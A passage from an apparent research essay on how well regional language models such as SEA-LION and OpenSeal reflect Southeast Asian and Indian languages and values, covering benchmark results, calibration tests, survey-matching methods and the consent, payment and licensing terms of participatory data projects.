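The smaller model has two baselines because its training started from Nano and ended with a merge with Lightning. It scored 4.7 points higher than Nano and 5.5 higher than Lightning. The larger model gained 14.1 points, and Tamil and Burmese account for about three fifths of that. Indonesian, which already had the highest score, gained only 2.3. At this size, regional training helped most where the original model was weakest, which is desirable for underserved populations. Burmese still scores far below every other language.

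The larger model gained more despite having less than a quarter as much continued pre-training. That could be because it has more capacity to learn, or because most of the gain came from the later training stages. The scores are for finished models only, so they don't show which explanation is right.

Most of the culture score comes from the test in *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026). A model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, if the first says that Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the second says that he bought bedding, the second contradicts the first because Golden Pillow is a kind of durian. The test measures knowledge, and a model could pass it without knowing what Thais think people should do. For Filipino, SEA-HELM adds KALAHI, which tests whether a model responds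 appropriately in everyday situations designed with Filipino speakers.

The larger model's culture scores rose in all seven languages. Burmese rose from 0 to 37.68, Tamil from 18.81 to 47.47, and Filipino from 53.07 to 71.72. The smallest gain was in Thai, from 50.18 to 61.99.

The smaller model's results were much less consistent. It beat both baselines in Filipino, Indonesian and Malay, but all three models scored 0 on Burmese culture. In Thai it scored 48.98, below both Nano (50.71) and Lightning (65.56). In Vietnamese it scored 50.31, above Nano (39.48) but well below Lightning (62.76). A Thai developer who can only run a model of this size would do better on this measure with NVIDIA's general model.

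SEA-HELM's safety tests now also check whether a model can recognise culturally inappropriate requests and replies, which bears on its grasp of norms. The larger model's safety score rose from 0 to 65.55 in Tamil but fell by 3.3 points in Filipino and 5.9 in Indonesian.

AI Singapore did not publish a comparison with version 4, and changing the starting model may have made performance in Burmese worse. If the Burmese culture score comes only from the three-way test, 37.68 corresponds to about 58% of answers right. Chomphooyod and colleagues gave version 4's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model the same kind of questions in Burmese, and it scored 86 out of 100 on the easier set and 79 on the harder one. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the scoring and instructions differed.

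### Languages that the training barely reached

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so common English words usually become one token each, while a word in a script its designers paid little attention to may become many. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, the Nemotron tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens as the earlier SEA-LION tokenizer.

A fixed budget of training tokens therefore contains about a fifth as much Lao writing as it would have with the earlier tokenizer. The model can handle about 128,000 tokens at a time, which now hold as much Lao as 25,600 did before, leaving less room for a conversation. Lao replies also take longer to produce, and on a service that charges by the token, the same answer would cost about five times as much.

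AI Singapore kept the tokenizer because replacing it would have meant changing the parts of the model that read and produce tokens. Tamil's large gain shows that a model can still learn a language that its tokenizer handles inefficiently. But developers who count training data in tokens will overestimate how much text in these languages they have given the model.

For Filipino, the problem was that the continued pre-training for version 4.8 included no text in the language, although versions 3 and 4 had used some. Filipino scores rose anyway. AI Singapore attributes this mainly to what the model learned from other languages, though the supervised examples included Filipino and probably helped. Training on Indonesian and Malay text may well make a model better at following instructions in Filipino, but that text contains little information about what Filipinos consider right. The scores could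 therefore rise even if the model learned almost nothing new about Filipinos themselves.

### OpenSeal and Sailor2

Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *OPENSEAL*, used a cheaper method. They started from OLMo 2, an English-only model whose training data is public, and trained a 7-billion-parameter version on about 26 billion tokens of sentences paired with their English translations. They added about 9 billion tokens of English text similar to the original training data so that the model would retain what it had learned. They spent less than $12,000 on computing.

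They also trained the same model on ordinary text in the regional languages instead of sentence pairs. That version scored 24.2 on a standard measure of translation from English, compared with 31.1 for OpenSeal. OpenSeal scored higher than SEA-LION 3.5 (25.4) and about the same as Sailor2 (31.1), even though the developers of both used many times more data and started from multilingual models. Sailor2 clearly beat OpenSeal on one of three reasoning tests, and the other differences were mostly small.

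This makes paired sentences an efficient way to teach a language, though, like Aya's translated data, they contain little information about its speakers. Nguyen and colleagues also examined the internal processing of the two models as they completed Chinese text. The model trained on sentence pairs relied more on English than the one trained on ordinary text, especially in its last few layers. That may be why it could use more of what it had learned in English. If so, it could also draw on English-language assumptions about family or religion, although nobody has tested OpenSeal for this. Nguyen and colleagues did not adjust OpenSeal's values or train it to follow instructions, and they advise caution in using it.

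OpenSeal's main advantage for studying values is that its training data is fully public. If it gave Lao speakers odd advice, researchers could search that data for the source. They can't do that with SEA-LION or Sailor2, which are built on models from companies that have not released all of their training data.

Sailor2's developers aimed for wider coverage. Nguyen and colleagues report that the developers enlarged Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 so that new training would displace less of what the model had already learned, then trained it on 400 billion tokens in 13 Southeast Asian languages and 100 billion in English. The 13 include Cebuano, Ilocano and Waray, three Philippine languages that are missing from SEA-LION's training and that few other developers are likely to cover.

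It is hard to say which of these models is best because their ranking depends on who chose the test. Ng and colleagues reported an average SEA-HELM score of 69.4 for their Gemma-based SEA-LION and 43.1 for Sailor2. But Sailor2 did better than the Gemma-based model in extended conversations in Indonesian and Thai, and it translated much better than SEA-LION 3.5 in the OpenSeal study.

### Whether regional models match local opinion

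None of these scores measures whether a regional model reflects what people in the region want. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested this in India by comparing six models built for Indian users with six general ones, including some on which the Indian models were based.

For one test, they took 94 questions from an international opinion survey on which Indians and Americans give different answers. They measured how similar each model's spread of answers was to each country's, then scaled the difference by how far apart the two countries were:

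$$\text{tilt} = \frac{\text{Sim}(\text{model, India}) - \text{Sim}(\text{model, US})}{1 - \text{Sim}(\text{India, US})}$$

A tilt of 1 means a model matches India completely, and −1 means it matches the United States completely. For example, if the countries' similarity to each other is 0.6, and a model's similarity is 0.7 to India and 0.8 to the United States, its tilt is (0.7 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.6), or −0.25.

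No model tilted significantly towards India when the researchers asked the questions in English without further instructions. Sarvam-M, the strongest of the Indian models, had a tilt of −0.22. It was closer to American opinion than Mistral 3.1 was, the French model that its developers built it from. In the survey question on military rule, 53% of Indians said it would be a very or somewhat good way to govern the country and 17% said it would be very bad, compared with 63% of Americans who said very bad. Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad".

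A developer might reasonably not want an assistant to praise military rule in any country, so a mismatch on this question isn't necessarily a failure. The more serious problem is that telling the models to answer as an average person in the country moved the average tilt by only 0.02. Asking in Hindi moved it by 0.06. If the models had learned Indian opinion but didn't express it by default, the instruction should have made a larger difference.

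A second test placed the models on the two World Values Survey scales that Zhang and colleagues also used. Without special instructions, all six Indian models were further from India's position than the United States was. Under some instructions, Sarvam-M was closer to India's position than the United States was, but Mistral 3.1 was closer still.

Regional training did not reliably add knowledge of customs either. Mistral 3.1 answered 81% of questions about Indian culture correctly and Sarvam-M 79%. On questions about Indian etiquette, accuracy fell from 61% for Mistral 3.1 to 35% for Sarvam-M, which is close to guessing. In one question, a guest passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral 3.1 identified the problem, but Sarvam-M did not. There were only 29 etiquette questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

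Agarwal and colleagues also asked 115 Indian participants to write short texts, most of them with suggestions from either Sarvam-M or OpenAI's GPT-4o. Essays written with Sarvam-M were very slightly more similar to unassisted Indian writing. When participants wrote about food or a public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant chose Indian Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue. Telling the model that the user was Indian made all of its first suggestions Indian, but its descriptions were still generic, such as spices that "tell a story".

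The most likely explanation is where the training data came from. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developers of almost all the Indian models had relied on instruction data translated from English, or on very little local data compared with the original training data. This fits the evidence from Aya, where speakers' own writing was a small share of the training mixture.

The study doesn't show that SEA-LION fails in the same way. It tested small, now old models built for India, and AI Singapore gave its models far more regional text than some of the Indian developers could give theirs. But regional training did not bring models closer to local values in the best direct test so far, so anyone who claims that it has done so for a particular model now needs to show it.

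### Regional models against frontier models

General models have also improved quickly, and regional developers have to keep up with them. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* compared models on Arabic tests in December 2025. Models designed for Arabic did worse than both open and closed general models. The best open model, a general one from Qwen, averaged 0.786 out of 1. However, the newest Arabic family in the comparison, AceGPT-v2, was more than a year old by then. The result may be better evidence of how fast a regional model becomes outdated than of whether specialising in Arabic helps.

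Chomphooyod and colleagues offer a fairer comparison, with newer models on questions about eight Southeast Asian countries. GPT-5.2 drafted the questions and people from those countries checked them. The harder set consists of questions that the researchers had rewritten until two simple models got them wrong. These are the scores out of 100 in the regional languages:

| Model | Easier set | Harder set |
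| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.5 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 78.7 |
| SEA-LION 4 (Qwen, 32B) | 89.0 | 81.9 |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 86.6 | 79.5 |
| SEA-LION 4 (Gemma, 27B) | 87.5 | 77.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 87.2 | 76.9 |

The best SEA-LION model scored slightly below the two commercial models on the easier questions and within 0.1 points of Gemini on the harder ones. With 717 harder questions, a score is typically uncertain by about 1.5 points, so the 0.1-point difference is too small to show which model is better. SEA-LION did best on the harder Malaysian questions (82.4, compared with 74.4 for Gemini and 71.9 for GPT-5.4), and Gemini did best on the Burmese ones (86.5, compared with 79.2 for SEA-LION). Each country has only about 90 harder questions, so these gaps are less certain than their size suggests. AI Singapore also helped to create the test, and Google and OpenAI have since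 released stronger models.

This is still an impressive result for a model anyone can download. But comparing it with the model it was built from tells us more about the effect of regional training, which raised Qwen's scores by about 2.4 points on each set. Gemma's scores rose by only 0.4 and 0.7 points, although AI Singapore had trained it on about five times as much text, so more regional text does not automatically produce more regional knowledge.

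Chomphooyod and colleagues then gave the original Gemma model the name of the culture and a short summary of the topic with each question. This raised its score by 2.8 points on the easier set and 0.7 on the harder one, at least as much as regional training had. Developers can therefore supply many missing facts in the prompt, without further training. This works for a dish or a musical instrument because it has an encyclopedia article. There is usually no such article on how bluntly Lao families want to hear bad medical news, so someone would have to ask them before a developer could add the answer to the training data or the prompt.

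### When a regional model is still worth building

If a commercial model scores higher than a regional one, someone who only wants a correct answer in Thai should probably use the commercial model. The case for the regional model depends on what people can do with it that they can't do with the commercial one.

The most important benefit of open weights is that people can change the model. In the Indian study, instructions barely shifted the models' opinions, so a community that wants different behaviour may need to retrain the weights. A hospital in Vientiane could download SEA-LION, train it on its patients' preferences, and keep using that version for as long as it liked. Companies that sell access to a closed model may allow some customisation, but they decide how much, and they can withdraw the model. The hospital could also download and train a general model such as Qwen or Gemma, so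 SEA-LION has an advantage only if its regional training has made it better at Lao. SEA-HELM does not currently test Lao.

Regional developers also don't have to favour large populations, whereas a company that ranks projects by total benefit would. A programme with a duty to the whole region has a reason to include Waray or Ilocano, as Sailor2's developers did, even if these languages would add too few users to interest a global company. A regional programme can still leave out a major language, as AI Singapore did when it omitted Filipino text from version 4.8.

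To build SEA-LION and similar models, researchers have collected regional text, recruited native speakers and written tests such as SEA-NLI. Developers of general models can use the published parts of this work too, so some of a frontier model's lead could come from regional projects. The work also outlasts any one model. AI Singapore has moved from Llama to Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron as starting models in little more than two years, and it could reuse its data and tests each time.

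Training has become fairly cheap. OpenSeal's budget works out to about $8 per processor-hour. At that rate, the final training runs for the 120-billion-parameter SEA-LION 4.8 would have cost roughly $70,000, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. OpenSeal's entire computing budget would pay only about 850 people at PRISM's rate, and far fewer if interviewers had to visit them at home. A developer with a little money left over would probably learn more about Lao speakers' values by paying some of them for their views than by training again on translated sentences.

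## Testing whether a model has learned a population's values

A developer who pays Lao speakers for their views and trains a model on the answers still has to test whether the model learned anything about Lao speakers in general. This requires comparing the model's predictions with the preferences of Lao speakers who supplied none of the training data. Better Lao grammar or greater confidence would not show that the model had learned this.

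### What counts as success

Training has reduced a model's uncertainty about a population if the model is well calibrated and predicts more accurately than before what members outside its training data want. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right.

Training can raise a model's confidence without raising its accuracy. Suppose a model predicts which of two replies each Lao user would prefer. At first it is 60% confident in each prediction and right 60% of the time. After further training it is 90% confident but still right only 60% of the time. The Brier score can measure this change. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct prediction, 0 for an incorrect one), so lower is better. Here it rises from 0.24 to 0.33, which is worse than the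 0.25 a model would score by always giving a probability of 50%.

This matters when the system acts on its predictions. In the earlier example, if an unwanted direct answer does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, answering directly is worthwhile only when a user is more than 75% likely to want it. If the model predicts with 60% confidence that users want direct answers, the system would stay cautious. At 90% confidence, it would answer directly and lose 0.6 per user on average.

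Developers have to check calibration separately for each group. Suppose 90% of users belong to a well-served population and 10% to an underserved one, and the model predicts every user's values with 80% confidence. If it is right about 82% of the first group and 60% of the second, it is right about 80% of the time overall and looks well calibrated, even though it is overconfident by 20 points about the underserved group.

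The best recent evidence on whether a model has learned a population's values comes from a test of factual knowledge. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions from native sources in 11 language groups. The models were often highly certain about cultural subjects they knew little about, so users had no warning that an answer was unreliable. Models may be overconfident about values too, but the benchmark did not test that.

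When people disagree, high confidence about individuals is also the wrong goal. If 60% of Lao speakers prefer one reply, training can reduce the model's uncertainty about that share. The model might estimate the share at between 30% and 80% before training, and between 55% and 65% afterwards. Its accuracy about individuals might not change, so a test that recorded only individual predictions would not show the improvement. The model is well calibrated on estimates like these if about 90% of its 90% ranges contain the true share.

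### Matching survey answers

The most common tests give a model multiple-choice questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with those of real respondents. OpinionQA uses American polls, and GlobalOpinionQA combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. Researchers record the probability that the model gives each option, or how often it picks each one, and measure the distance between that distribution and the human one. For options with a natural order, a common choice is the Wasserstein distance:

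$$D = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left|P_k - M_k\right|$$

Here *K* is the number of options, *P*<sub>k</sub> is the share of people who chose one of the first *k* options, and *M*<sub>k</sub> is the model's total probability for the same options. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if everyone chose the option at one end of the scale and the model's probability is all on the option at the other end.

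Suppose a survey asks whether doctors should tell dying patients the full truth always, sometimes or never. In the population, 50% answer "always", 20% "sometimes" and 30% "never". The model gives these options 80%, 10% and 10%. The population and the model differ by 0.3 on "always" (0.5 and 0.8) and by 0.2 on "always" and "sometimes" combined (0.7 and 0.9). The distance is the average of these two gaps, 0.25, which gives a similarity of 0.75.

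That number means little without a baseline. If the worldwide average were 60%, 20% and 20%, a model that gave this answer for every country would have a similarity of 0.9 here without having learned anything specific to this population. Real models behave somewhat like this. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries were very close together, near the middle of almost every scale. The study therefore measured alignment in a way that also accounts for how far a model's answers for a country differ from the global average.

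Errors about different groups can also cancel out. In the earlier example of two communities of equal size, 80% of one and 30% of the other want direct answers. A model that swapped the two percentages would still match the overall figure of 55%.

Even if a model's survey answers perfectly matched a population's, that would show only how the model answers surveys. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of three ways to measure a model's values, in which the measured values were only weakly related to how the model behaved in situations where values mattered. People also may not want an assistant to hold the same opinions they do, which is probably why the model trained on the American public's constitution matched public opinion slightly less well on OpinionQA.

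### Tests that local people helped to write

Other tests start from situations in people's lives. Montalan, Ngui and colleagues (2024), in *Kalahi*, describe a set of 150 everyday requests in Filipino. Chomphooyod and colleagues built SEA-NLI to test cultural knowledge, and Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested whether models recognise requests and responses that are harmful or culturally inappropriate. AI Singapore includes all three in its SEA-HELM suite. Local people had a different role in each:

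| Test | Who wrote the items | Who decided the right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KALAHI | Four Filipino speakers, with revisions from 17 others | The same people, with a check by three more |
| SEA-NLI | GPT-5.2, from Wikipedia topics | 27 annotators from eight countries |
| SEA-SafeguardBench, requests on local topics | Native speakers from seven countries | The writers, who wrote safe and unsafe versions |
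| SEA-SafeguardBench, content about local taboos | Researchers' templates for requests, GPT-4o for responses | Majority vote of four annotators |

KALAHI comes closest to testing values. In one item, a nine-year-old at a family reunion asks what to do when their grandmother holds out her hand. The best answer is to take the hand gently and press it to one's forehead, a gesture of respect called *mano*, and a wrong answer is to shake it. The focus groups insisted on adding personal details, such as the user's income or religion, because the best answer often depended on them.

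In the original test, researchers computed which of several prepared answers a model assigned the highest probability. Three Filipinos who had not helped write the test chose the best answer 89.1% of the time on average. The best of nine models, all small by current standards, scored 46.0%, and guessing would give 24.3%. With only 150 items, a score is typically uncertain by about four percentage points, so the test distinguishes models from people more reliably than it ranks similar models.

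All three Filipinos chose the official best answer on 111 items, and only one of them did on eight. Each item has one best answer, so a model can't score higher for knowing that Filipinos disagree. The consensus is also narrow, because it reflects people who grew up or spent most of their lives in Metro Manila.

What people usually do may also differ from the advice they want. In another item, a parent who is not rich asks how to help an eight-year-old with severe flu. A model advised taking the child to hospital, which Montalan and colleagues considered culturally irrelevant because many lower- and middle-income families would avoid the expense. They may be right about what many parents would do first. But a parent with a seriously ill child might want to know when to see a doctor, so a model could lose marks for an answer the user would value.

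The latest SEA-HELM also has a version of KALAHI without prepared answers. The model writes its own answers, and another language model grades them using criteria specific to each request. This is closer to real use, but the judge may have learned little about Filipino life. Even random mistakes by the judge shrink the measured differences between models. If two models answer suitably 60% and 70% of the time, and the judge is wrong about 15% of answers of either kind, their scores will be 57% and 64%. If the judge scores generic advice too highly, it could rank the worse model first. Native speakers should grade a sample of the same answers in each language, since a judge that is reliable in Filipino may not be in Burmese.

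SEA-NLI's annotators changed about 9% of the labels that GPT-5.2 had proposed, so human checking was necessary. They then agreed almost completely, as expected for questions about food, landmarks and musical instruments. Every item appears in both English and a regional language, which is the test's most useful feature. Across 17 models, answers were right only in English in 3–31% of cases, probably because of a language error, and wrong in both languages in 8–26%, probably because of missing knowledge. Researchers could use the same design to test for values, as long as they remember that bilingual people may want different things in each language.

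SEA-SafeguardBench's annotators disagreed more about cultural content than about general safety. Some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe, for example, and others did not. Tasawong and colleagues gave items without a clear majority a third label, "sensitive". But the models they tested could output only "safe" or "harmful", so the researchers counted sensitive requests as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. The test therefore could not show whether a model had learned that people disagree about an item. The annotators' guidelines also combined tradition with regulation, so a "harmful" label could mean that people disapprove of something or that the state restricts it.

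The models did much better where the answers were clear. In regional languages, GPT-4o scored 98.1 out of 100 at ranking harmful items above safe ones for requests that native speakers had written to be safe or unsafe, and 59.7 for requests about local taboos. The score also falls when fewer items count as harmful, which may account for some of the gap.

A developer who looks only at SEA-HELM's overall score will learn very little about values. The suite averages results by task, then by type of ability, then by language. KALAHI contributes only about 1% of the total if each step weights its parts equally, and the other six languages have no equivalent test.

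### Predicting ratings that the model has not seen

The most direct test is to hide some of the ratings, train the model on the rest, and see how well it predicts the hidden ones. The accuracy figures for PRISM in earlier sections come from tests of this kind. If researchers hide one rating in five at random, most participants will appear in both parts of the data, and a model can do well by learning those individuals' habits. To test whether it has learned the population's values, researchers have to hide everything that some participants contributed.

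Evaluators also need to know the highest accuracy a model could reach, which is below 100% because people are not perfectly consistent. Suppose raters see the same pair of replies twice, don't remember their first answer, and make the same choice 80% of the time. If all raters are equally consistent, each choice matches the rater's usual preference about 89% of the time, so even a model that always predicted that preference would be wrong roughly one time in nine.

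Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that a language model with a stated objective could supply choices where no human choices exist. Using one in place of an underserved population would be convenient, but the test would then measure agreement between two models that may both be wrong.

A more serious limitation is that hidden ratings come from the same volunteers as the training data, so they have the same selection bias. A model could score very well on both accuracy and calibration because the test includes nobody from the groups it misjudges.

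### How much the format of a question matters

Researchers who test models with surveys assume that the answers reflect something stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this assumption on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with answers from 15 countries, listing the options in ascending or descending order and asking for either a number or the full text of the answer. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than that. A researcher who used a single format could therefore mistake an effect of the format for a cultural difference.

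They then had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the five models which they preferred. Requiring the models to give reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. Changing the model's role between hiring manager, applicant and career coach also significantly changed the results on three dimensions, though not all the same ones.

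Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when GPT-4o had to choose between two countries. When they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time, for all pairs of 11 countries. The result depended on the format, but this does not show which result is right. GPT-4o may have learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer, and a forced choice can make a tiny preference look large.

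Telling the models which country to represent did not solve the problem. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from human answers as countries' answers were from each other. Optimising the prompt with examples reduced the ratio to 1.94. Some of the gap probably comes from comparing a model's single answers with averages over many people, which are less extreme. Even so, a developer in this test would have done better to use another country's survey results.

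People's answers also depend on the order of options and the number of points on a scale. Khan and colleagues compared the format effects with differences between countries, but not with how far the same changes would shift people's answers, which limits the findings. They do not regard such tests as fundamentally invalid, but they recommend that researchers publish their plans before running an evaluation and try to overturn their own results.

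They also tested whether a match on some subjects predicts a match on others. When they grouped countries by only one or two of six cultural dimensions, the groups resembled those based on all six barely more than would be expected by chance. This was true of both real survey data and models' answers. A developer who wants to know how a model handles medical advice therefore has to test it on that subject.

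### Language ability and opinion

A model that gets better at a language might also learn more about its speakers' views. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models. They asked each model to imagine surveying several people on a subject and to write down their answers. The prompts did not name a country, because users rarely do. They used GPT-3.5 to label each imagined answer as for or against. They then calculated the share in favour for each subject and measured how closely the pattern across subjects matched the results of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

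Among the Gemma models, greater language ability went with a closer match to opinion in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. There was no clear relationship in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the models with better language ability matched opinion less well. Each family had only three models, so one unusual model could change these results. Still, they show that a developer can't assume a model that is better at Dutch will match Dutch opinion more closely.

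Consistency was a better predictor than language ability of how closely a model matched opinion. Models that gave similar answers to repeated questions matched more closely, partly because erratic answers can't correlate strongly with anything. A later model could therefore match opinion better just because its answers vary less, without having learned anything new about the population.

The best match was a correlation of only about 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the study correlated at 0.7 to 0.95. The two figures use slightly different kinds of correlation, but the gap is large enough to suggest that copying a neighbour's survey results would again have worked better than asking the model.

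All four languages have plenty of text compared with Lao or Chichewa, and the models are now old. *CultureScope* (2025) found similarly that models' cultural ability for Spanish and Chinese cultures depended on cultural knowledge, not just on knowledge of the language. Neither study covered an underserved population, for which a model's fluent text could differ more from local opinion.

### Better methods from 2026

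*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) accepts that current tests are unreliable but objects that Khan and colleagues treat instability as one phenomenon. The objection is useful because different kinds of instability need different remedies.

Some variation is random, and repeating the test reduces it. AI Singapore now runs each model eight times on SEA-HELM and repeatedly resamples the test items to calculate 95% confidence intervals. *MSQA* used five runs per model. But repetition does not remove the effects of format. Khan and colleagues used the setting that makes a model's output as predictable as possible, and the order of the options still changed the answers. Researchers therefore have to vary the order and wording, then report both the average and the spread. If a model answers "agree" 70% of the time when that option comes first and 50% when it comes last, the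 average is 60%, but the 20-point difference shows that the answer is unreliable.

Some variation in a model's answers is appropriate. Someone may want frank advice from a career coach and gentler words from a friend, so a model that responds differently in the two roles may understand people better than one that doesn't. Averaging the model's answers across roles would hide this difference. Researchers should instead ask people about both situations and check whether the model's answers change in the same direction as theirs.

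*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* also describes tests of logical consistency. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and one that agrees with a statement should disagree with its opposite. If a model fails these tests, there is good reason to distrust its survey answers. But passing is weak evidence that it has learned a population's values, since it could be applying another country's values consistently.

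### A study that could show that uncertainty fell

None of these tests combines new people, separate results for each group and a measure of confidence. A study that did could work as follows, again using Lao speakers as the example:

1. **Record a baseline.** Lao speakers write 40 requests, each with two replies that some people would plausibly prefer. Before any new training, the developer records the model's estimate of the share of each subgroup that prefers each reply, with a 90% range. The developer varies the wording and order, and fixes the method of analysis in advance.
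2. **Train two versions.** One learns from the participatory data. The other learns from the same amount of ordinary Lao text, so that the developer can tell whether any improvement comes from people's preferences or just from more practice in Lao.
3. **Survey new people.** Interviewers visit a random sample of 600 adults, 200 from each of three subgroups, none of whom supplied training data. They read the replies aloud so that people who don't read can take part. With 200 people, a measured share is typically off by about 3.5 points.
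4. **Compare each subgroup separately.** The developer checks whether the estimates became more accurate, whether the ranges became narrower, and whether they still contain the survey results as often as they should. The model should also beat simple alternatives, such as using the overall Lao average for every subgroup or borrowing results from Thailand.
5. **Repeat the survey.** Two years later, interviewers ask a new random sample the same questions.

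These invented results for two of the subgroups show why the fourth step matters:

| Subgroup | Average width of 90% ranges before | Width after | Ranges that contained the survey result before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urban | 50 points | 20 points | 90% | 90% |
| Rural | 60 points | 20 points | 90% | 45% |

The model's ranges for urban Lao speakers are much narrower and still contain the result nine times in ten, so it has learned about this group. For rural speakers, it has only become more confident. Until better data is available, the developer should go back to wide ranges for rural speakers, and to cautious answers where a mistake would do serious harm.

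The second survey tests whether the model's knowledge is still accurate. Sampling error in the difference between two samples of 200 is typically about five percentage points, so the study could reliably detect only changes of ten points or more on a single question. If opinion has moved outside ranges that were accurate two years earlier, the developer needs to collect new data or widen the ranges as the data ages.

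If a household interview costs ten times PRISM's rate, each survey would cost about £63,000. That is a lot for one small project, but the same answers could test any number of models, as long as the questions stay private until the models are tested. KALAHI's prompts and answers are online, so a future model could score well on them because it was trained on them.

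## Consent, ownership, payment and control

The 600 Lao adults in the survey described above would provide the evidence, but the developer would choose the questions, keep the answers and decide whether to change the model. Most participatory projects divide power in roughly this way, giving contributors plenty of freedom while they write or rate something but very little before or after.

### Who decides at each step

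The main projects differed in who chose the questions, who edited or discarded the answers, and who set the terms for reusing them. In all of them, developers kept control over whether to change a product.

| Project | What contributors decided | What others decided | Reuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | Their subjects, messages and ratings | Researchers chose the models and the survey questions | Anyone may use the human-written text, even commercially |
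| Aya | What to write, how formal to be, and how to correct each other | Organisers set the guidelines and the scoring | Anyone may use the data, even commercially |
| Collective Constitutional AI | What to propose and how to vote | Researchers removed, merged and reworded statements and set the cut-off | The votes and the analysis code are public |
| SEA-LION 4.8 | Native speakers helped to plan and build the tests | AI Singapore chose the languages, starting models and training data | Anyone can download the models |

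Aya's volunteers had the most influence over content. They wrote so much in Wolof, a West African language missing from the original list, that the organisers added it. Singh and colleagues report that volunteers also disputed the coordinators' assumptions about which varieties counted as separate languages. For Telugu, a language of southern India, the team included as many traditional poems called Sathakams as it could find. But none of this gave volunteers a say in how much of their writing Cohere would use or what the company would build.

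In Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues told participants that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, and then used the rules to train a research model. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Participants had no formal way to ask why the company left out the others. Because the researchers published the votes and their code, outsiders can at least recalculate the constitution with a different cut-off.

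Withdrawing gets harder as a project goes on. PRISM's participants could stop at any point, but the researchers paid them only for the stages they completed. The consent form gave them 14 days to withdraw their data. Under the more generous terms of the published dataset, anyone can have their entries removed on request, but they must prove who they are, which connects their name to answers stored under a number. Removal also doesn't affect copies that other people have downloaded or models they have already trained.

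### Pay, points and credit

Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM participants £9 an hour wherever they lived. That was less than Britain's minimum wage for people aged 23 and over, then £10.42, but about eight times South Africa's. Such an offer can be hard to refuse where wages are low, and someone who badly needs the money may discuss their religion or marriage with a chatbot when they would rather keep those subjects private.

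The people who compared the two models in Collective Constitutional AI earned at least $15.50 an hour, California's minimum wage. Aya's volunteers earned leaderboard points, two for writing a new pair and up to three for reviewing and editing an existing one, so a small correction could earn more than an original account of a local custom. The organisers also posted gifts to committed volunteers but could not get them to Somalia, Yemen or Palestine; sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294.

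Cohere could probably have afforded to pay its volunteers. If each of the 138,844 pairs they wrote from scratch took five minutes, paying them at PRISM's rate would have cost about £104,000. Singh and colleagues describe the unpaid volunteers as motivated by community, identity and social justice, and some wrote pairs with their grandparents. Payment per pair might have attracted people who cared less about the result, and getting money to contributors in a war zone can be difficult. But an unpaid project excludes people who can't afford to work for nothing, and they may want different things from the people who volunteer.

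Neither project gave contributors a share of later profits. Kirk and colleagues call participation in PRISM "thin", partly for this reason and partly because they could not give participants any power over the models that companies deploy. Individual royalties would be hard to calculate, since nobody can easily tell how much one rating contributed to a model trained on millions of examples. Charging for the whole dataset and spending the money on the community is simpler, but requires a licence that lets the dataset's owners charge.

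### What open licences allow

Aya's organisers released its data under the Apache 2.0 licence, and PRISM's human-written text is under Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY). Both licences let anyone copy, adapt and sell the material as long as they credit the source or keep its notices. The publishers can't revoke either licence for anyone who follows its terms.

This openness has benefits for underserved populations. Aya's coordinator for Malagasy planned events where people would use the data to build voice apps for speakers who can't read, and nobody needed Cohere's permission. An open dataset can also spare people from answering the same questions for every new developer.

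The main objection is that permission to use data is worth most to those who already have engineers and processors. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025), in *The Esethu Framework*, argue that open licences assume that all users have roughly equal means, when the companies best placed to profit from an African dataset are often outside Africa. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* makes a similar complaint. (CIPIT is a law and technology research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.)

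Even within one project, the terms can protect participants' contributions less than the models or their replies. In PRISM, a company may make commercial use of what participants wrote, but the models' replies are under a non-commercial licence and also subject to the terms of the companies that made the models. Cohere released Aya 23 and Aya Expanse for non-commercial use only. A start-up in Madagascar can sell a product built on the volunteers' Malagasy pairs, but it would need Cohere's agreement to sell one built on Aya Expanse. A "share-alike" licence, which requires people to release adaptations on the same terms, might have prevented this, but it is legally unsettled whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data.

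### Licences that favour a community

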